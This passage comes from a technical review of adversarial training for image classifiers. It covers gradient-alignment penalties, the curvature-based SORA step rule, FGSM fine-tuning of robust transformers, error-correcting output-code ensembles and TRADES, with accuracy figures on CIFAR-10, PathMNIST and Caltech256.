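Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, also from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss. The program computes the input gradient at the clean image and at a random point $x+\eta$ within the budget, and measures the angle between the two:

$$\Omega = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)$$

The penalty $\Omega$ is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Training minimises the loss on single-step examples plus $\Omega$ times a coefficient, usually 0.2 on CIFAR-10. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the permitted region, a single step is close to the best attack, and the loss is unlikely to have a hidden peak between the image and the end of the step.

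The penalty requires extra gradient computations at every training step. It also limits curvature in all directions, including those an attacker would never use, and Teymourian and colleagues argue that this lowers clean accuracy. They tried five penalty strengths on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images in nine classes, and the best network reached only 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

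SORA adjusts the length of the step instead. If $g$ is the gradient at the starting point and $p$ is the list of its signs, the loss after a step of size $\alpha$ is roughly

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, p^\top H p$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $p^\top H p$ is the curvature of the loss along the step. If the curvature is negative, the loss reaches a peak and then falls. Computing $H$ would be far too slow, but the gradient $g'$ at the end of the step contains the information needed. The slope along the step is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p \cdot g'$ at the end, and their ratio $r$ gives the location of the peak:

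$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

With a step of 8/255, if half the initial slope remains at the end, $r$ is 0.5 and the peak lies at 16/255, so the step could have been longer. If $r$ is 0, the step ended on the peak. If $r$ is −1, the loss was falling at the end as fast as it rose at the start, so the step overshot the peak at 4/255 and brought the loss back to its starting value.

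The end gradient requires almost no extra work, because training already runs backpropagation on the altered image and only has to continue to the pixels. For each batch of images, SORA then does the following:

1. Add random noise within the budget and compute the gradient.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, between 0 and the current $\alpha^*$.
3. Take the step, clip only to the valid pixel range, and train on the result.
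4. Use the new end gradient to update a running average of $r$.
5. Compute $\alpha^*$ for the next batch from that average, with 0.02 in place of $\alpha$ and a cap of twice the budget.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's benefit over random noise is negligible. With training at 8/255, SORA reached 48.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD and N-FGSM reached 48.73%, though SORA's clean accuracy was almost a percentage point higher. After the first few batches, $\alpha^*$ stayed at its cap, so the curvature rule rarely had any effect.

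The difference was much larger on PathMNIST, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54% with SORA, 1.90% with N-FGSM and 0.42% with plain FGSM. This comparison gives SORA an advantage, because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings and left the other methods at their developers' recommended settings. When they halved N-FGSM's step size, its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD reached 37.08%, compared with 45.56% for SORA. The same change lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%, which supports their narrower claim that SORA needs less tuning from one dataset to the next.

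The cosine between the two gradients can also give early warning that the accuracies under FGSM and PGD will separate. In one run of plain FGSM training, it began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the separation was visible.

### Starting from a robust network

Plain FGSM training is much less likely to cause catastrophic overfitting when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained Swin transformer, an image classifier, on new sets of images. FGSM caused no catastrophic overfitting at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 and 1.39 points lower, respectively, than that of seven-step PGD training, and it took about a quarter of the time.

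On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, the remedies did not improve robust accuracy. Averaged over four ways of fine-tuning, it was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with random starts and 53.68% with gradient alignment, which took 51% longer.

Linear probing, one of the four ways, keeps the hidden layers fixed and trains only the final layer. Robust accuracy with FGSM was 52.21%, compared with 50.13% when the whole network was retrained, and clean accuracy was also higher. Linear probing never collapsed, even at 32/255. Most of the robustness therefore came from the hidden layers, and an ordinary linear output layer was enough to preserve it.

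These results don't show that plain FGSM is safe for training from scratch. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD, although it is a different kind of network from the transformer. For the fine-tuned networks, they report peak accuracy under ten-step PGD, which can hide a later decline. The savings also begin only after the first round of adversarial training.

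### Output codes under adaptive attacks

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, revisited the output codes that Tramèr's group had broken. They gave each of the 16 bits a separate network and trained each network to get its bit right by a fixed margin. For comparison, they built versions in which two or four bits shared most of their layers, and ensembles of ordinary softmax networks.

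Their attacks followed the earlier break. They used the logit difference as well as cross-entropy, removed the tanh in some runs, and counted a success at any of 200 steps. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, before any adversarial training:

| Output | Separate networks | Clean | FGSM | Strongest max-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 84.4% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
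| Softmax | 16 | 90.9% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, four bits share layers | 4 | 88.5% | 41.2% | 1.4% |
| 16-bit code, two bits share layers | 8 | 87.5% | 57.2% | 7.1% |
| 16-bit code, nothing shared | 16 | 85.8% | 67.9% | 26.4% |

The second row is the control missing from Verma and Swami's tables. Sixteen softmax networks have no robustness left under the strongest attack, so the number of networks can't explain the 26.4%. The last three rows suggest that the code helps only when an attacker has difficulty flipping several bits together. FGSM again exaggerates the benefit, since the best ensemble loses more than half of its FGSM accuracy under the stronger attack.

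The 26.4% may still be too high. Philippon and Gagné ran only untargeted attacks, whereas Tramèr's group had targeted each wrong class in turn from several random starts. Philippon and Gagné also report each attack separately instead of combining the results image by image. They rule out serious gradient masking because accuracy falls to about zero at a budget of 0.08. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the attack finds every adversarial example at a budget of 0.031.

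### Output codes with adversarial training

The 16-network ensemble was then trained on attacked images in two ways. In the first, PGD attacked the whole ensemble, and all 16 networks trained on the same altered images. But an attacker may need to flip only four bits to change the decision, which can leave up to twelve networks training on changes that weren't aimed at them. In the second, PGD attacked each network separately, and each trained on the images hardest for its own bit.

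| Training images | PGD steps in training | Clean | Stronger of two PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Attacks on the whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Attacks on each network | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Attacks on each network | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |

Adversarial training clearly adds robustness to the code, but the experiment doesn't show whether the code adds anything to adversarial training, because it includes no adversarially trained softmax network or ensemble for comparison. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a single PreActResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, nearly the same budget. The 16-network ensemble reached only 44.2%, on a less demanding test. The networks differ in design, so this isn't a fair test of the code, but it gives no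 sign of a large benefit.

A fair test would train classifiers with softmax and with the new output layer on both clean and attacked images, using the same hidden layers and the same total number of networks for each. The attack used in training would also need a loss suited to each output layer. Otherwise the gradient may round to zero, and the attack would leave the training images unaltered.

Changing the training loss under a fixed output layer is easier to test. TRADES, a method from 2019, adds a penalty to the clean loss for any difference between the network's probabilities on an image and on its attacked version. In the comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, whether TRADES or ten-step PGD training was more accurate depended on the budget, which a test at only one budget would have missed. TRADES was 1.5 points less accurate at 3/255, about equally accurate at 9/255 (45.87% against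 45.94%), and 3.1 points more accurate at 17/255 (20.05% against 16.96%).

### The best current figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 53.44%. The most robust, a very large convolutional network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reached 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks a different WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first.

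At the low end of the scale, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 43.21% for the 2020 model that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with random-start FGSM. The 32-point gap between this model and the leader in Bunzel's list comes from years of changes to architecture, data and training. A new output layer's gain of a few points over a small softmax baseline is small compared with that gap.

Robust models are still less accurate on clean images, contrary to the 2014 result on MNIST. The leading model in Bunzel's list classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same or a similar design for 96 of the 98 models, and the robust versions were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images.
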